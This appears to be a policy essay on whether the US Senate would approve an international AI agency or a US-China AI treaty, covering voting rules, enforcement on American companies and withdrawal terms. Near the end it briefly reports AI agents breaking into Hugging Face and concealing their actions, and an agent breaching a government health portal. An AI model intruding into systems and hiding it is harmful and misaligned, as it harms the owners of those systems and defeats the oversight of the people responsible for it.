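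On September 22, 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected the idea of a global body to govern AI, according to a Greek article on enikos.gr that recounts a Politico story. He said the United States was far ahead of China and that he would not stifle AI, which he called bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

His administration had also opposed the UN's scientific panel on AI, which can only write reports. The United States lost that vote 117–2, and no NATO ally voted with it. Giving an AI agency weak powers might reassure a future administration, but it evidently would not satisfy this one.

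An existing AI treaty gives the United States most of the protection it could ask for. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature, and the Biden administration signed at once. The convention lets each country decide how far to apply its duties directly to private companies, and it does not cover national security. Its conference of members can recommend action but cannot order it, and an amendment takes effect only when every member has accepted it. The United States has not ratified the convention. Biden had only four months left in office after signing, so his failure to send it to the Senate is weak evidence about Democratic support. Trump has shown no interest in it.

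Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. On September 25 the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. China confirmed both the next day but called the technology AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

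Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's claim that they had agreed a human should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Such an agreement would go further than a 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Bessent described no way to check compliance. China's state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi wanted to keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in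 Miami in mid-December.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that even for the incident channel to work, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow.

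### Support for a deal is not support for an agency

On September 23, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland asked Trump to seek a formal AI agreement with China. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they wanted common rules for developing, testing and using advanced models, with a way to verify compliance, and asked him to consider a mutual pause in development. They cited the nuclear arms agreements with the Soviet Union as precedent. A release on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, also mentions global standards.

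The letter shows that a real group of senators wants binding limits on AI, but not that they would let other countries outvote the United States. In a two-country agreement, neither country can be outvoted, because a majority requires both. The senators' proposal is therefore closest to the two-country council, and it is almost no evidence of how they would vote on a 35-member board.

The 17 signers were also only about a third of the 47 Democrats then in the Senate, and no Republican signed. Chuck Schumer, who has since beaten Van Hollen in the vote for majority leader, was pressing Trump at the time to keep advanced chips from China. A senator can easily support both chip limits and what the signers asked for, but Schumer will have the most say over what reaches the floor. Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, praised Trump's talks with Xi but said it was "very important that we continue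 to lead" in AI, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*.

The survey evidence has a similar gap. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) calls public support for limiting AI development plausible in the United States and Britain but says that data from most countries are sparse. A 2023 survey by Elsey and Moss, which Finke cites, estimated that about half of American adults would support a pause on some AI research and about a quarter would oppose it. But people who support a pause may feel differently about one that foreign governments can impose. Senators also respond to how strongly people feel. In 1935, a popular president lost the World Court vote because of a flood of telegrams to senators.

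### Five tests

| Test | Two-country council | IAEA-style board with binding limits | Weighted votes under the 1973 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 votes | Very unlikely as drafted, possible for a narrower treaty | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| Ordinary statute | Possible, though opponents would call it arms control | Possible if Americans can reject its limits | Possible, with the IMF as a partial precedent |
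| President alone | A promise about the government's own conduct | Advice only | Advice only, with no secure funding |
| Enforcement at home | A very large new law | A new law and a regulator | A new law, unless the agency controls something companies need |
| A later president leaves | The agreement probably collapses | The agency continues without the US | The agency loses its largest member |

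### Finding 67 votes

From January 2027, a treaty would need at least 11 Republican votes even if all 56 Democrats supported it. The two-country design has the advantage of familiarity, because the Senate has approved several treaties in which the United States and a rival inspected each other. One of them, New START, passed with 13 Republican votes.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require far more than New START did. They concede that it would give up the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. One article would probably be enough to prevent ratification. If a country had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, it could, as a last resort, sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data center. The other parties would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as an act of aggression. Lodge objected in 1919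 to a duty to defend other countries, and this treaty would go further by asking senators to accept in advance a possible Chinese strike on American soil. The Council would review an attack afterward, but it normally acts by consensus, so an attacker with a seat could probably block a finding against itself.

A narrower treaty could keep the two-country council, drop that article and set the limit above the size of current training runs. It would have the best chance of the three designs and come closest to what Van Hollen's group requested, but it would also contain a US veto.

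The IAEA-style board would have a much worse chance in the Senate because it could forbid an American company to train its next model. The Senate rejected the disabilities convention even though that treaty's committee could only make recommendations.

Weighted votes would reassure senators more, since under the 1973 rule the United States would need only three allies. It found just one in the February vote on the UN's AI panel, though it found 56 in the November vote on the Russian AI resolution. Members of a weighted agency would be more likely than General Assembly members as a whole to share American interests, because most would have AI industries of their own. Opponents would still cite the February vote, and they would need to persuade only 34 senators to block ratification.

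### Statutes and presidential agreements

A statute approving an agency in which the US has no veto would need only four Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, or none if the Democrats change the filibuster. Trump could veto the statute until January 2029, so it probably has to wait for a president who supports such an agency.

The two-country draft covers everyone, including the armed forces, so opponents would argue that it limits armaments. The 1961 arms control law allows Congress to approve such limits by legislation, but scholars like Yoo would still insist on a treaty. The weighted agency would be easier to approve. Congress authorized US membership in the IMF by statute and supported the satellite system that became INTELSAT in the same way. However, neither organization could order a private company to stop doing business, and the IMF gave the United States a veto.

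A president acting alone could go about as far as Trump has gone with Xi. He could promise that federal laboratories would stay under a limit if Chinese ones did, or send an observer to the board, but he could not bind a private developer. He would also need money from Congress. Scher and colleagues propose that the Council's members pay the regular budget, so without that money the United States would fall into debt. If votes depended on investment, as they did at INTELSAT, it would lose votes.

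### Making American companies comply

The draft agreement shows how much law a strict AI agency would need. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a facility open to monitoring. Companies would need the technical body's approval to ship AI chips between sites. Whistleblowers would get protection even if they had signed confidentiality agreements.

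The United States took three years after ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention to open its chemical plants to inspectors, so a 120-day deadline would be unrealistic unless Congress had passed the implementing law before the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could take the chips under its power to seize private property for public use. It would have to pay their owners, probably an enormous sum.

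An American veto would help in court, because companies would find it harder to claim that Congress had handed its power to foreigners if nothing took effect without American consent. The requirement for inspectors' approval would not have that protection, because a Chinese official could forbid private activity inside the United States by withholding a signature. Judges might well refuse to enforce that ban even if Congress had allowed it.

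The draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence, because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the calculations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a fixed limit on training would allow roughly nine times as much effective training after two years. But a ban on publishing or discussing algorithms would face a First Amendment challenge, and a treaty cannot override the Bill of Rights. Scher and colleagues note that the government already limits the publication of nuclear research, but that field is narrower and has far fewer researchers.

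The IAEA-style board would be safest from challenge in American courts if an American regulator had the right to reject its limits. The United States could then exempt itself from a limit but could not block it for other countries.

The weighted agency could avoid some of this if it supplied a service, as INTELSAT did. For example, an agency that owned computing capacity could write its limits into customers' contracts. This would work on small developers and foreign companies, but the largest American developers could buy their own chips and ignore the agency.

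### How a later president would leave

Finke's paper covers eight sets of agreements on weapons and the environment. None specified conditions for ending the whole treaty, and they mostly dealt with withdrawal by a single country. An AI agreement needs to address both, because its supporters usually want the limits to loosen once AI is safer, and a government that sees no prospect of this has a reason to quit.

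Finke recommends a fixed period of limits, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing them. A country could leave earlier only in extraordinary circumstances and with four months' notice. He derives the four months from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice at once could be free to respond by the time the outsider had finished building. Of 86 agreements in an earlier study, about 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

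The scenario is reasonable, but an election may be the greater danger to American membership. If a new president gave notice on January 20, the United States would be out by May 20. Requiring extraordinary circumstances would hardly slow him, since treaties with such clauses usually let the departing country judge whether the circumstances qualify. George W. Bush used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Paris Agreement's three-year bar on giving notice protected American membership much better, though a long bar would leave members exposed in the situation that worries Finke.

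His new organization would also raise the veto question again. If its members decided by majority when to raise the limits, senators would be approving a body that could keep American companies restricted over American objections. If they decided by consensus, China alone could keep the limits in place. Finke recognizes part of this problem. He warns that countries might see a council of experts with this job as a limit on their sovereignty, and he ranks sovereignty second only to whether the conditions track the real danger. A fixed expiry date with a new vote in Congress would be simpler, and senators would like it better. But he points out that developers who expected the agreement to lapse would spend its last months preparing to race ahead.

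An American exit would affect each design differently. The two-country agreement would probably collapse, since China would have no reason to accept limits alone. An IAEA-style board could continue, and its members could refuse to buy American models that broke its limits. An agency with weighted voting would lose its largest member and probably its largest contributor. The possibility of exit would give the United States strong leverage in any dispute, even without a formal veto, because other members would have to consider whether each vote might cause it to leave.

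### How a body without a veto could pass

Supporters could point out that the United States belongs to the IAEA and the chemical weapons agency without a veto in either, and that both were controversial when the Senate voted on them. An AI agency could copy their terms: seats assigned by formula to the leading AI countries, warrants for inspections, protection for secrets, and a Senate vote on every amendment. It could start with a short list of dangerous activities and exclude ordinary AI products.

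It would also help if Congress passed a domestic law first, as it did before the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment. If that law limited the largest training runs, American developers would want foreign competitors to face the same limit and might lobby for an agency that could impose it. Developers who expected to stay well under the limit would have little to lose.

For senators who distrust China, the most persuasive argument against a US veto may be that China would have one too. Under the draft agreement, both Council members must approve a challenge inspection, so China could block one at its own data centers. Under the chemical weapons rules, the accused country cannot vote, and the inspection goes ahead unless enough other members vote to stop it. A senator who wanted inspectors inside Chinese data centers might accept some risk of the United States being outvoted. China joined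 the chemical weapons agency on those terms, so it has been willing to join at least one body in which it can be outvoted.

A disaster could change many Senate votes, though nobody can say how many. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done, according to VOA, citing Reuters. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Two months after the July attack, the United States and China agreed on their incident channel. A disaster that killed people would presumably lead to more than that. But the Senate rejected the League of Nations after the First World War, and the UN Charter it approved after the Second gave the United States a veto.

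### Why the Senate would probably refuse

Opponents could accept nearly all of this and still vote no. The IAEA and the chemical weapons agency dealt with weapons that few American companies wanted to make. An AI agency would regulate one of the country's most valuable industries, and most of the countries on its board would have no leading developer to lose. A narrow agency might pass, but it would be the least able to prevent a disaster, and senators would ask why the US should join. If the charter let the agency expand its powers by majority vote, they would object to that instead.

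Negotiators could offer a US veto to win those senators back, but China would then ask for one too, and the agency could not act against either of the two countries it most needed to control unless both agreed. Under the draft agreement, if an American president suspected a secret Chinese training run and China refused an inspection, he would have to rely on American intelligence, sanctions or sabotage, all of which he could use today without a treaty. The treaty would add a Chinese promise and some routine inspections. In return, American companies would accept limits that China could keep in place for as long as the United States remained a member.

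Industry support could also quickly turn into opposition. The chemical companies knew in 1997 roughly what the convention would cost them, because the United States had already decided to destroy most of its chemical weapons. AI developers cannot know what a limit will cost them in five years, and they would have a strong reason to lobby against any board that could tighten one. Hesitant Republicans would hear from AI developers, groups like Heritage Action and voters who dislike the UN. Supporters would need 11 of them to keep supporting the agency through months of hearings and a floor debate, and its first unpopular decision might come after the next election.
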